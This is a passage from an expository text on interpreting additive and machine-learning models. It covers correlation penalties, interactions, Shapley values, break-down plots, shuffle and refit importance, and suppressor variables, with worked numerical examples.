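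The problem is worse for flexible models. A *neural additive model* trains a small neural network for each input and adds up their outputs, and nothing in ordinary training stops two networks from learning large effects that cancel. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, propose a penalty that discourages this. They compute the correlation between every pair of terms, ignore the signs, and average the results. Training then minimizes

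prediction error + λ × average absolute correlation between terms

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average is 0 if no two terms are correlated and 1 if every pair is perfectly correlated.

In a linear formula with numerical inputs, the only way to reduce this penalty is to set a slope to exactly zero, because any other change to a slope can flip the sign of a correlation but not change its size. A neural additive model can also reduce the penalty by changing the shape of its curves.

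Siems and colleagues first test the penalty on artificial data in which the outcome equals one input and a second input is irrelevant. When the two inputs are identical, networks trained without the penalty use both, while those trained with it rely on one, with neither input favored. When the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the penalized networks use the relevant one more often. The penalty has hardly any effect when the inputs are independent.

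Another test shows why it is better to correlate terms than inputs. One input is a random number Z, and the other is its absolute value |Z|, which is also the outcome. The inputs are uncorrelated because Z is equally likely to be positive or negative, but a network can turn Z into |Z| and use the same information twice. The correlation between the two terms is 0.92 without the penalty and −0.03 with it, and the penalized network's predictions are almost as accurate. A grid of input correlations would show a white cell in both cases.

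Siems and colleagues then apply the penalty to six real datasets. In their most detailed example, they train 60 networks with the penalty and 60 without it to predict house prices in Californian districts. The penalty reduces the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and increases the typical prediction error by about 10%. It also shrinks the terms for population and number of households, which are large and mostly cancel in the networks trained without it. The term for median income, which has little correlation with the others, barely changes.

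The main alternative is an *L1 penalty*, which shrinks the terms themselves and removes some entirely. On the Californian data, it led to larger errors than the correlation penalty and flattened the latitude term's peaks at San Francisco and Los Angeles. It also does little to reduce correlation. In an artificial example with seven related inputs, the average correlation was 0.22 with no penalty, 0.21 with L1 and 0.03 with the correlation penalty. Both penalties made the predictions slightly worse.

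However, a low average can hide a strong correlation between two terms. The Californian example has nine inputs and therefore 36 pairs, so one pair could have a correlation close to 1 even if the average were 0.05. The penalty also doesn't depend on the terms' spreads, so a correlation between two negligible terms counts as much as one between the two largest. A term correlation display of the trained model would show both problems.

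### What the penalty changes

Sreenath, Gatti and Jehel (2025), in *Breaking the Black Box*, use the penalty in a model that predicts how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake. The model has separate terms for magnitude, distance, soil and other factors, and is trained and tested on data drawn from 20,998 recordings. The highest correlation between two terms is 0.961 in a model without the penalty and 0.658 in the final model. The two models also weight the recordings differently, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. The remaining correlation comes partly from the design, because the network for magnitude feeds into the network for fault type.

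The final model's mean squared error is 0.624, compared with 0.561 for an ordinary neural network. Sreenath and colleagues attribute the gap to the penalty and to random starting values. But the ordinary network can also learn joint effects of several inputs, which the additive model mostly can't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect on the error.

Even terms with no correlation can be closely related. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) train networks on two inputs with a correlation of 0.9. As they strengthen the penalty, the correlation between the terms falls, but a curved relationship remains. They suggest penalizing nonlinear dependence as well. The outcome in their example depends on the smaller of the two inputs, which no sum of separate terms can reproduce. But Siems and colleagues found the same kind of curved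 relationship in a test with two identical inputs, where such a sum fits perfectly.

The most fundamental objection to the penalty is that it changes what the terms measure. Pfeuffer and colleagues distinguish the *direct effect* of an input, its contribution while the other inputs stay fixed, from the *residual effect*, what remains after removing everything the other inputs can predict. They prove that a term with no dependence on another input is always at least as close to the residual effect as to the direct effect. In the horsepower formula, removing the part of the top-speed term that displacement predicts would reduce the term's spread from 68 to 41. Someone who wants to know how the prediction changes for a faster car with the same engine needs the original term.

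Pfeuffer and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts disease from a brain scan and the patient's age. Some differences between brains are due to age but may still affect the risk of disease, and a scan term uncorrelated with age would leave those differences out.

The case for the penalty is that direct effects are hard to estimate when inputs are strongly related. For a model with two terms, Pfeuffer and colleagues show that the mean squared error of either term is at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of the whole prediction, not counting noise that no model could predict. ρ is the highest correlation that any curve for one input can have with any curve for the other. If both terms are straight lines, ρ is the correlation between the inputs. This upper limit is 2.8 for a correlation of 0.80, but 278 for the 0.998 in Rousseeuw's experiment. A formula could therefore predict very well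 even if its terms were badly wrong.

They propose training the network for the scan first, then using different data to re-estimate only its last layer together with the effect of age. In simulations with artificial images, this approached the correct effects with less data than the other methods they tested, including the 2023 penalty, which had the unrealistic advantage that they used the correct answer to choose its strength. These simulations had one complex input and one simple one, so they don't show which method is better for tables with many similar inputs.

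*ADHAM* (2025) presents a model of survival times that does not penalize correlations between terms. The model learns the effect of each input separately from the assignment of patients to subgroups, and the paper reports that the terms are stable across training runs. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) penalizes joint effects of inputs instead of correlations between terms, and describes the two penalties as complementary.

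A pale cell in a term correlation display means something different if the model was trained with a correlation penalty. In an ordinary linear formula, a pale cell for two numerical inputs means that the inputs have little correlation. In a penalized model, the inputs may be nearly identical, and the cell may be pale only because training reduced the correlation between their terms.

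## Interactions and models that are not a sum of separate terms

So far, each input has had its own term. Separate terms are not enough when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Such an interaction may appear as a product in a formula or be implicit in a more complex model.

### A product in the fuel formula

One of Rousseeuw's fuel formulas multiplies acceleration by torque, the turning force of the engine. In gallons per thousand miles, it reads

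fuel use = 21.35 × log(weight) − 2.115 × acceleration − 0.003403 × acceleration × torque − 2.45 (alarm) − 1.69 (satellite navigation) − 101.8

Acceleration is again a time in seconds, and torque is in pound-feet. The two equipment amounts apply only to cars with that equipment. One extra second lowers the prediction by 2.44 gallons for a car with a torque of 95, and by 3.67 gallons for a car with a torque of 457. The coefficient of −2.115 is the effect of one extra second at zero torque, which no working car has.

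Torque could be counted from another starting point c, just as temperature can be counted from the freezing point of water or from absolute zero. With a for acceleration, t for torque, and b and d for the two coefficients:

b × a + d × a × t = (b + d × c) × a + d × a × (t − c)

Both sides give the same prediction for every car, but the right side moves part of the product into the acceleration term. Measuring torque from 250 changes the acceleration coefficient from −2.115 to −2.966, and the spreads change with it.

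| Term | Spread, torque counted from 0 | Spread, torque counted from 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 6.73 | 9.44 |
| Log of weight | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| Acceleration × torque | 2.43 | 3.80 |
| Acceleration and product added together | 6.95 | 6.95 |
| Total prediction | 9.12 | 9.12 |

The correlation between the acceleration term and the product term goes from −0.09 to −0.77. In the second version, the acceleration term has a larger spread than the total, which was a warning sign in the experiment with near-duplicate inputs. Centring made the terms for travel class independent of the baseline category, but it doesn't help here because it only shifts each finished term up or down, and a new zero for torque changes the slope of the acceleration term.

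The explanation of a single case changes too. The second car in the data is an Alfa Romeo that takes 10.7 seconds to accelerate and has a torque of 95. The fourth is an Aston Martin that takes 4.6 seconds and has a torque of 457. The table shows how much each of the two terms contributes to the difference between the predictions for the two cars.

| Aston Martin minus Alfa Romeo | Torque counted from 0 | Torque counted from 250 |
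|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | +12.90 | +18.09 |
| Acceleration × torque | −3.69 | −8.88 |
| Together | +9.21 | +9.21 |

Both columns are correct, but a reader who saw only one would mistake its acceleration figure for a fact about the formula.

Changing the zero of acceleration would cause a different problem, because it would move part of the product into a term for torque alone, which this formula lacks. Someone who measured acceleration relative to 9 seconds and refitted the same terms would therefore get different predictions. Including a separate term for each input in the product avoids this.

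### Grouping the terms

Rousseeuw plots a product of inputs on its own axis, in neutral grey and without an arrow. The axis shows how far the product moves the predictions in the formula as written, but a reader could easily mistake the spread along it for the importance of the interaction. The *predictor effects gallery*, a guide to effect plots in R, warns that interaction coefficients need to be interpreted together with the coefficients of the inputs involved.

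A safer plot uses one axis for the sum of all the terms that share an interaction. For acceleration and torque, this axis has a spread of 6.95 regardless of where the torque scale starts. But the height on this axis depends on both inputs, so the axis can't be labeled in seconds. Groups can also become large. If torque also interacted with weight, all three inputs would share one axis.

When one of the two inputs is categorical, the plot can keep its axis labels. If the effect of weight differed between petrol and diesel cars, the axis could have one set of weight labels for each fuel.

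In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) separate the interaction from the rest of the model without choosing a zero by hand. They fit the best possible sum of separate effects to the model and call the remainder the *pure interaction*. They prove that this split is unique under mild assumptions. For a product of two independent inputs, the pure interaction is the product of the inputs after subtracting each one's mean. For dependent inputs, it also depends on how they are related in the data, so the same formula can have different pure interactions in two datasets.

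Their own plots use this split to divide a model's predictive power rather than a single prediction. In a model of house prices, longitude and latitude are of limited use separately but very informative in combination with the other inputs, because together they determine a location. An ordinary bar chart of importance would give each one a single bar, hiding the difference between its value alone and in combination.

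### Curved terms

An additive model, with its one curve per input, needs almost no new methods. Subtracting the average height of each curve over the data gives the prediction terms. Spreads, staircases, profile lines and the term correlation display all use only the values of the terms, so they work as before. (Whether the data determine the separate curves is another matter.)

The labels and arrows need more care. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the curve for the hour of the day may rise towards the morning commute, fall, and rise again in the evening. Several hours then appear at the same height on the axis, and a single arrow cannot show the direction. A small plot of the curve next to the axis would solve both problems.

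### Computing a Shapley value

A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and a single tree may use several inputs. A neural network mixes its inputs in every layer. Neither model has a separate term for each input, so an analyst must first divide each prediction among the inputs. The most common method is the Shapley value.

The calculation starts from a function v(S), the prediction when the inputs in a set S have the case's values and all the others have reference values. The Shapley value of an input is the average change in v when that input joins, over all orders in which the inputs can join. For d inputs, this is

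φ_j = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

Two inputs can be replaced in only two orders. The next table starts from the Alfa Romeo and replaces its acceleration, its torque or both with the Aston Martin's. It omits weight and equipment because they do not interact with these inputs.

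| Values taken from the Aston Martin | Change in predicted fuel use |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Acceleration | +14.87 |
| Torque | −13.18 |
| Both | +9.21 |

Acceleration adds 14.87 to the prediction if it comes first and 22.39 if it comes second, raising it from −13.18 to +9.21. Its Shapley value is the average, +18.63. Torque lowers the prediction by 13.18 if it comes first and by 5.67 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −9.42. The two values add up to the gap of 9.21.

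The separate changes of +14.87 and −13.18 add up to only 1.69. The remaining 7.51 is the interaction, and the Shapley values give half of it to each input. This calculation uses only the predictions, so it doesn't depend on which torque value the formula treats as zero.

The choice of reference values affects the contributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so the prediction is 1. If both reference values are 0, each input is credited with half of the prediction. If the first reference value is 1 and the second is 0, the second input is credited with all of it, because only that input differs from its reference value.

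The Shapley value is so popular because, for a given v, it is the only rule with four properties: the contributions add up to the total change, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never changes anything gets zero, and the contributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the contributions. The equal split of an interaction follows from these properties. It is a convention for sharing credit, and the fuel formula does not require that acceleration get half.

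The computation needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible for more than twenty inputs. Software therefore samples random orders or uses shortcuts for particular models. *TreeSHAP*, for example, computes exact values for tree ensembles in a reasonable time.

### When Shapley values equal prediction terms

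For a linear formula, the long calculation gives a familiar answer. Suppose v(S) averages the prediction over the data for all inputs outside S. With intercept a, it is then

v(S) = a + Σ b_k x_k (inputs in S) + Σ b_k × mean of x_k (all other inputs)

When input j joins, its mean is replaced with its actual value and nothing else changes:

v(S with j) − v(S) = b_j × (x_j − mean of x_j)

The right side doesn't contain S, so the change is the same in every order, and its average, the Shapley value, equals the prediction term. For instance, Braund's five terms on the *Titanic* are also his Shapley values in log-odds, if the two columns for class count as one input. A staircase display and a waterfall plot therefore have steps of the same lengths.

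The same argument works for curved terms if the average height of the curve replaces b_j times the mean. The argument fails if v averages only over cases that resemble the one being explained, because one input's value then carries information about the others.

### What an interaction takes away

For two inputs that are multiplied together, the contribution of acceleration against a single reference car is

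(a − a′) × [b + d × (t + t′)/2]

where a′ and t′ belong to the reference car. The contribution depends on the car's torque as well as its acceleration. Compared with the Alfa Romeo, 4.6 seconds is worth +18.63 for the Aston Martin, but only +14.87 for an equally quick car with the Alfa Romeo's torque. The acceleration axis therefore can't have labels in seconds.

A scatter plot of an input's contributions against its values is the natural replacement. In an additive model, with contributions measured as above, all the dots lie on one curve. Vertical scatter at the same input value shows that other inputs affect the contribution.

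The contributions for a case still add up to its prediction, so the plots can still show their spreads, profile lines and covariances, without input labels. When we compared the Bentley and the Kia, the reference was the average car, and it cancelled out of every difference. But with an interaction, the reference may affect the difference between two cases.

The type of model also affects the plot. Lin and Fukuyama trained a decision tree (89% accuracy), a set of boosted trees (94%) and a neural network (96%) on simulated data like those in their clustering example, where two inputs interact. The contributions formed the same four main groups in all three models. The single tree's contributions also formed many tiny groups, because a single tree can output only a limited number of different values. A plot of its contributions would show gaps that don't exist in the data.

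### Break-down plots depend on order

A *break-down plot* is a waterfall plot for a single order of the inputs. Each bar shows how the average prediction changes when one more input is fixed at the case's value. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) applies it to a random forest (a tree ensemble) that predicts survival on the *Titanic* from age, sex and class. For a two-year-old boy in second class, the forest predicts a 96% chance of survival. The table shows the contributions in percentage points.

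| Input | Order: sex, class, age | Order: sex, age, class | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | −19 | −19 | −9 |
| Class | −7 | +48 | +24 |
| Age | +81 | +27 | +41 |

Second class counts slightly against him in the first order but is his greatest advantage in the second. In the first order, class comes before age, so the comparison involves passengers of all ages, and most of those in second class were adults. In the second, class comes after age, so the comparison is with small children in all classes, and the forest predicts much poorer chances for those in third class.

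Gosiewska and Biecek prove that the Shapley value is the average of the break-down contributions over all possible orders, of which there are six here. The average of +24 for class is a fair compromise between the orders, but it doesn't show how much the contribution varies between them. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest adding a bar to each contribution to show its range over many random orders. A wide bar indicates an interaction, not too little data.

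Another popular method, LIME, fits a linear model to the forest's predictions around the boy's values. It gives age −0.16, sex +0.41 and class −0.03, all opposite in sign to the Shapley values.

Their own solution, *iBreakDown*, searches for pairs of inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, as with acceleration and torque. If the difference is large enough, the plot shows the pair as one bar. For the boy, age and class together contribute +53.5 points, which leaves only about +2 for sex. The single bar is stable, but it doesn't separate the interaction from the separate effects of age and class.

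To find out how common interactions are, they ran this method on 28 datasets with four models each and explained 50 cases per model. They report that about 71% of the 5,600 explanations contained interactions, but the counts they print for each dataset add up to much less than that.

| Model | Explanations with an interaction, out of 1,400 |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees with one split each | 205 (15%) |
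| Boosted trees up to two levels deep | 466 (33%) |
| Boosted trees up to three levels deep | 650 (46%) |
| Random forest | 715 (51%) |
| All four | 2,036 of 5,600 (36%) |

The first row should be zero, because a tree with one split uses only one input, so a sum of such trees can't contain an interaction. The 205 false detections come from eight datasets, and in three of these the method found interactions in all 50 cases. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the false detections to correlations between inputs. The scale may also be a cause. Boosted trees for a yes-or-no outcome typically add up in log-odds, so if the benchmark explained probabilities, as in the boy's example, some apparent interactions would come only from converting log-odds to probabilities. Either way, the benchmark shows that additive explanations often leave something out, but it doesn't reliably measure how often this happens.

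### What to report with a set of contributions

The reference, the order and the scale have all changed the contributions in these examples, and a finished plot may reveal none of them. Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes such contributions should report ten things:

1. The model and the exact output, such as log-odds or a probability.
2. What counts as one input, and any grouping or rescaling before plotting.
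3. The reference point.
4. How the method represents a missing input.
5. Which orders, subsets or paths it uses.
6. Which mathematical properties it guarantees and which it doesn't.
7. The number of samples, the random seeds and the resulting uncertainty.
8. Whether the contributions change when the model's weights or training labels are scrambled.
9. A measure of how stable the contributions are, or how well they match the model's behaviour.
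10. Known ways in which the method fails in that setting.

Much of this is trivial for a linear formula, because its terms are exact, so there are no samples to report, and the order of the features doesn't matter. The caption should still state the output, how dummy columns are grouped and which data the averages come from. If the formula contains a product, the caption should also give the zero point of each input in the product.

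### Displays that show the interaction

Some newer designs draw interactions directly instead of dividing them among the inputs. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) explains one case at a time by filtering the data. For a bicycle-rental record from a winter weekend, it first draws the average prediction for each hour over the whole dataset, which peaks at rush hour. It then draws a second curve using only weekend records, with one afternoon peak instead of the rush-hour peaks, and a third using only winter weekends. Colour fills the gap between the last two curves. An optional view divides this gap into the newly added input's own effect and its interaction with the earlier inputs.

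The filter keeps at least 50 records, even if some of them aren't very similar to the case. Because all the records are real, the software never has to predict rentals for an impossible combination, such as winter in July. But winter records also differ in temperature and daylight, so the gap labelled "winter" may include the effects of both. The size of each gap also depends on the order of the filters, as in a break-down plot.

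*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) changes the model instead. Its *conditionally additive local model*, or CALM, can have several curves for one input and uses a simple rule to choose between them. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the hour contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off.

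The usual alternative is to add a two-dimensional surface for each interacting pair. In the comparison model, the hour has its own curve and also appears in seven surfaces, so it has no single contribution. CALM gives each input one contribution per case, and these contributions average zero over the data. A predictions plot could therefore show the CALM model with two sets of labels on the hour axis.

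CALM must still attribute each interaction to one of the inputs involved. An interaction between hour and working day could appear as two curves for the hour or as different working-day effects at different hours. The training procedure keeps whichever version best reproduces a more complex model and drops the other if it adds too little. The rules can also cause hidden jumps. Temperature has one curve up to 6 a.m. and another from 7 a.m., so changing a record's hour across that boundary changes the temperature contribution even at the same temperature. A dotted line on the hour plot marks the jump, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals.

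The loss in accuracy is moderate. Across 24 datasets, CALM beat an ordinary additive model on 11 and tied on 13. Against boosted trees with pairwise surfaces, it won on one, tied on 12 and lost on 11. In a study with 25 participants, people answered 54% of questions about the hour correctly with CALM's curves and 34% with a curve and heatmaps. The researchers didn't balance the order of the two displays, so practice may account for part of the difference.

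### Words in a language model

Contributions for the words in a prompt are harder to add up. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simple transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't represent a sum of word weights except in trivial cases. It averages over the words, so a text that repeats one word gives the same output at any length, whereas a sum would keep growing. Shapley values for words still add up to the change in the output, but they can't reliably predict the effect of deleting several words. *SPEX* (2025) gives an example in which "never" and "fails" each get a positive score, although only the combination is positive. Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained for interpretability in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, represents the context through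 human-readable concepts and a remainder before it predicts a piece of text. The contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the score of each candidate, so a predictions plot could show them. The input words have no such sum, so the method measures their effect against a marker that the model learned to treat as missing text.

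## What the plots show about reliance on an input

A reader who sees a widely spread term on a predictions plot will probably say that the model relies on that input. This could mean three different things:

- The formula *uses* the input: its output changes when somebody changes this input alone.
- The input is *hard to replace*: accuracy falls when somebody removes it and refits the formula.
- The input is *informative*: knowing its value helps to predict the target.

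A large prediction term shows only that the formula uses the input. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) makes a similar distinction between algorithmic importance, which concerns one fitted model, and population importance, which concerns the process that produced the data. It treats causal importance, or how the outcome would have changed if the input had been different, as a separate question. For a linear formula fitted by least squares, short equations relate the spread of a term to all three kinds of importance.

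### Shuffling an input

A common way to test how much a model relies on an input is to shuffle that input's values among the cases and measure how much worse the predictions become. In the horsepower data, for example, each car would keep its own length and displacement but get another car's top speed.

Let e be a car's original error (outcome minus prediction), f_j its original term and f_j′ its term after shuffling. The new error is e + f_j − f_j′. Averaging its square over all cars and all possible shuffles gives

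new mean squared error = mean of e² + mean of (f_j − f_j′)² + 2 × mean of e(f_j − f_j′)

The middle part is 2s_j², because f_j and f_j′ both have variance s_j² and are unrelated. The last part is zero, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every input. So

rise after shuffling = 2s_j²

Ranking inputs by spread therefore gives the same order as ranking them by this test. Shuffling displacement would raise the mean squared error by 2 × 8,425 = 16,850 squared horsepower, which would increase the typical error from about 38 horsepower to about 135.

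The middle part is the average squared change in the predictions when the input is shuffled, and it equals 2s_j² for any formula that adds up one term per input, however badly it fits. The last part can differ from zero when the formula is applied to new data. If an input is pure noise but got a large coefficient by chance, the errors on new data would be correlated with its term, and the last part would be −2s_j². Shuffling the input would then change nearly every prediction without making the predictions less accurate on average.

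### Removing an input and refitting

We can find the loss from removing an input by splitting the input into the part that a linear formula can predict from the other inputs and the remainder. If the other inputs explain a share R_j² of the input's variance, the remainder contributes a variance of s_j²(1 − R_j²) to the prediction.

When somebody removes the input and refits, the other coefficients change to take over the predictable part. They can't take over the remainder, which is uncorrelated with all of them. So

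rise after removal = s_j² × (1 − R_j²)

Verdinelli and Wasserman give the same result for linear models and call this loss LOCO, for "leave out covariates".

Each row sum in the term correlation display shows how informative an input is by itself. In a least-squares fit, a numerical term has the same covariance with the outcome as with the prediction, and this covariance is its row sum c_j. A formula with only this input lowers the mean squared error by c_j²/s_j² compared with predicting the average for everyone.

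The table applies these equations to the horsepower formula. The errors are in squared horsepower and approximate, because they come from rounded correlations.

| | Displacement | Top speed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared spread of the term | 8,425 | 4,676 | 34 |
| Share of the input explained by the other two | 69% | 64% | 31% |
| Rise in error after shuffling | 16,850 | 9,350 | 68 |
| Rise in error after removal | 2,600 | 1,700 | 23 |
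| Fall in error when it is the only input | 20,500 | 19,400 | 5,800 |

Shuffling displacement worsens the predictions more than six times as much as removing it and refitting the formula, because the refitted formula can partly replace displacement with top speed. Length has a negligible term, but on its own it would explain about a quarter of the variance in horsepower. A small term is therefore no evidence that an input is uninformative, since the formula may get the same information from other inputs.

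### Near-duplicates

The gap between shuffling and removal is widest for inputs that are almost copies of each other. If two inputs each have a standard deviation of 1 and a coefficient of 1, and their correlation is 0.998, shuffling one raises the mean squared error by 2. Removing one raises the error by only 1 − 0.998² = 0.004, which is 500 times less, while removing both raises it by 4.

Somebody who removed the inputs one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this *correlation distortion*. The tiny loss is correct, since either input is dispensable, but a user could easily take it to mean that the output doesn't depend on the input. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest measuring the loss for a growing group, starting with one input and adding the most closely correlated others one at a time. A term correlation display would help to choose the group.

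Shuffling has the opposite weakness, because it creates cases that could not exist. In Rousseeuw's experiment with near-duplicates, x1 and x2 were the sum and the difference of a loan's duration in months and the number of dependants. An applicant with one dependant who wants a 48-month loan has x1 = 49. If shuffling replaces his x2 with the value 5 from a six-month applicant with one dependant, the formula evaluates a 27-month loan to somebody with 22 dependants. A linear formula will produce a prediction for this applicant, but we can learn little about real loans from it.

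### An input that only removes noise

Suppose one microphone records a voice and a background hum, and another records only the hum. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the voice. In a formula, an input that likewise contains nothing of the target but removes noise from another input is called a suppressor variable.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a simple case:

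x1 = z + noise

x2 = noise

prediction = x1 − x2 = z

The target z is either −1 or 1 with equal probability. The noise is independent of z and, for the table, is assumed to follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the term | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| Rise in error after shuffling | 10 | 8 |
| Rise in error after removal | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Fall in error when it is the only input | 0.2 | 0 |
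| Row sum, share of total variance | 100% | 0% |

A predictions plot would show two terms of nearly equal spread, both much larger than the total's spread of 1. This describes the formula correctly, since raising x2 by 1 lowers the prediction by 1, and without x2 the formula would lose most of its accuracy. But x2 and the target are independent, so the downward arrow for x2 does not mean that high values of x2 go with low values of the target. If x1 = 4 and x2 = 3, the terms are +4 and −3, and the −3 corrects the first term for noise.

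*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model then uses age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual, so the plot shows an age term even though the disease is unrelated to age.

Wilming and colleagues work out how much importance several popular methods would give each input in a slightly more general version of their example. Coefficients, shuffling, LIME and ordinary Shapley values all give the suppressor some importance. Keeping only the highest-ranked inputs wouldn't solve the problem, because a suppressor's coefficient can be more than twice that of the informative input. The methods that give the suppressor zero importance, such as the covariance between each input and the prediction, all take account of how the inputs are correlated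 in the data.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. That seems too strong, because x1 − x2 is easy to interpret as a formula. The mistake is to read it as a list of variables related to the target.

### Correcting additive models for suppressors

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, propose a method called PatternGAM that gives importance only to informative inputs. It starts from a trained additive model with one curve per input. For each curve, it computes

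covariance of the term with the total / variance of the total

This is the row sum as a share of the total variance, so in the microphone example it gives 100% for x1 and 0% for x2. Clark and colleagues find these shares hard to interpret because the curves can have any scale. They therefore fit a logistic regression for each curve that predicts the target from that curve alone. The regression multiplies the curve by a new coefficient. For a suppressor, this coefficient is close to zero, so the curve becomes flat.

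The separate fits have another advantage. Many training methods shrink coefficients, and the resulting formula might predict x1 − 0.5 × x2. The row sum for x2 would then be −50% of the total variance, even though x2 is as uninformative as before. A separate fit to the target would still give x2 zero.

The main test uses XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which researchers know which pixels are informative. *EXACT* (2024) describes the simplest version, where one class has a T-shaped pattern near the top left corner and the other has an L-shaped pattern near the bottom right. Smoothing the background noise makes pixels outside a shape share noise with pixels inside it, which turns the outside pixels into suppressors. Clark and colleagues report significant improvements over popular attribution methods and the usual reading of additive models.

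This benchmark counts importance outside the shapes as an error, so it favors the property PatternGAM was designed to have. A plot that correctly showed how a formula uses the surrounding pixels would score poorly. The result supports using PatternGAM to identify which inputs are informative, but not to determine what a formula does.

Clark and colleagues also apply the method to COMPAS, a dataset about predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and to the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. They report that it separates real information about the target from suppression in both. For deaths in the hospital data, Clark and colleagues distinguish three roles:

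| Role | Informative by itself? | How the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect cause | yes | hardly at all |
| Classical suppressor | no | to remove noise |
| Negative suppressor | somewhat | in the opposite direction |

Car length fits the description of a negative suppressor because it has a negative slope in the horsepower formula, although longer cars tend to have more horsepower.

Looking at inputs separately can also miss information. If the target is the product of two inputs that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, neither input predicts anything alone, but together they determine the target. Martin and Haufe (2026) make this argument in *cc-Shapley* with inputs of 0 and 1, which doesn't quite work because the product is then more likely to be 1 when either input is 1.

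### Should a plot hide suppressors?

Clark and colleagues give several reasons to worry about suppressors in explanations. Changing a suppressor doesn't change the real outcome, researchers waste time on hypotheses based on it, and people may reject a good model because it seems to use something irrelevant.

But the model does use it. If the second microphone breaks, the predictions become useless, and an engineer who had seen only a flat curve for x2 would have had no warning. A patient whose age was recorded wrongly would get a wrong prediction even if age had nothing to do with the disease. A lender has to name the factors it scored, whatever their relationship with repayment. Similarly, Verdinelli and Wasserman consider the coefficient in a linear model an unambiguous measure of importance, although they admit that this is debatable.

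The best choice for a predictions plot is to keep the terms as they are and print a measure of information beside each one. For car length, this could be its correlation with horsepower, about +0.5. A reader who saw that number next to a downward arrow would immediately see that the arrow doesn't describe long cars in general.

### Credit for an input that the formula never uses

Ordinary Shapley values replace a missing input with values from the whole dataset. *Conditional Shapley values* use only values that are plausible given the known inputs. This avoids impossible combinations of inputs, but it can assign a contribution to an input that the model doesn't use.

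Suppose a formula predicts horsepower from displacement alone. If it were refitted to the same cars, its single term would have a spread of about 143. For a car one standard deviation above average in both displacement and top speed, the displacement term is +143, and the formula has no term for top speed. The correlation between the two inputs is 0.80, so if their relationship follows a straight line, knowing only the car's top speed raises the expected prediction by 0.80 × 143 = 114.

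| Order | Credit for displacement | Credit for top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement first | 143 | 0 |
| Top speed first | 29 | 114 |
| Average (conditional Shapley value) | 86 | 57 |

Top speed gets 40% of the credit, although changing it would never change this formula's output. The 40% is meaningful as a measure of what can be learned about the prediction from top speed, but it is false as an explanation of how the formula reached its answer.

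Conditional Shapley values don't remove suppressors either. In the microphone example with x1 = 4 and x2 = 3, they are about +0.88 for x1 and +0.12 for x2, while the prediction terms are +4 and −3. Wilming and colleagues show that the value for x2 also depends on x1. It is positive here because x1 alone leaves the target uncertain, and adding x2 determines that it is 1.

### Why no measure is neutral

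Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that every measure of importance involves a compromise once inputs are correlated. They compare four:

| Measure | Problem |
|---|---|
| Loss after removal and refitting | Close to zero for near-duplicates |
| The same loss divided by the part of the input's variance that the others can't explain | Still affected by correlation in nonlinear models |
| Loss that would result if the input were independent of the others | Needs predictions for combinations with little or no data |
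| Shapley value of the losses over all subsets of inputs | Expensive, hard to interpret and affected by correlation |

Their examples with perfect duplicates show how much the measures can differ. If the outcome depends on one input and the others are exact copies of it, removal gives that input zero importance, while the Shapley value divides the credit equally among all the copies, including any with a true coefficient of zero. When inputs are exact copies, they would rather say that an input's importance can't be estimated than that it is small.

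Removing the effect of correlation has a drawback, and the trade-off has been called a "Faustian bargain". In one simulation, a second input is always close to three times the square of the first. Most combinations of the two never occur, so the model must extrapolate to them, and the measure that treats the inputs as independent is much too small.

They recommend dividing the loss by the unexplained variance. In a linear formula, this gives the squared coefficient, which correlation doesn't affect. But the result again depends on the inputs' units. In the horsepower formula, length would rank first if measured in metres and last if measured in millimetres, so the measure suits only inputs in comparable units.

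### An impossibility theorem and its conditions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution methods can be no better than guessing at a basic task, which is to tell how a model's output responds when one input changes near a given case. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some reference data.
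- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own function.

Ordinary Shapley values have both properties, and so do centred prediction terms.

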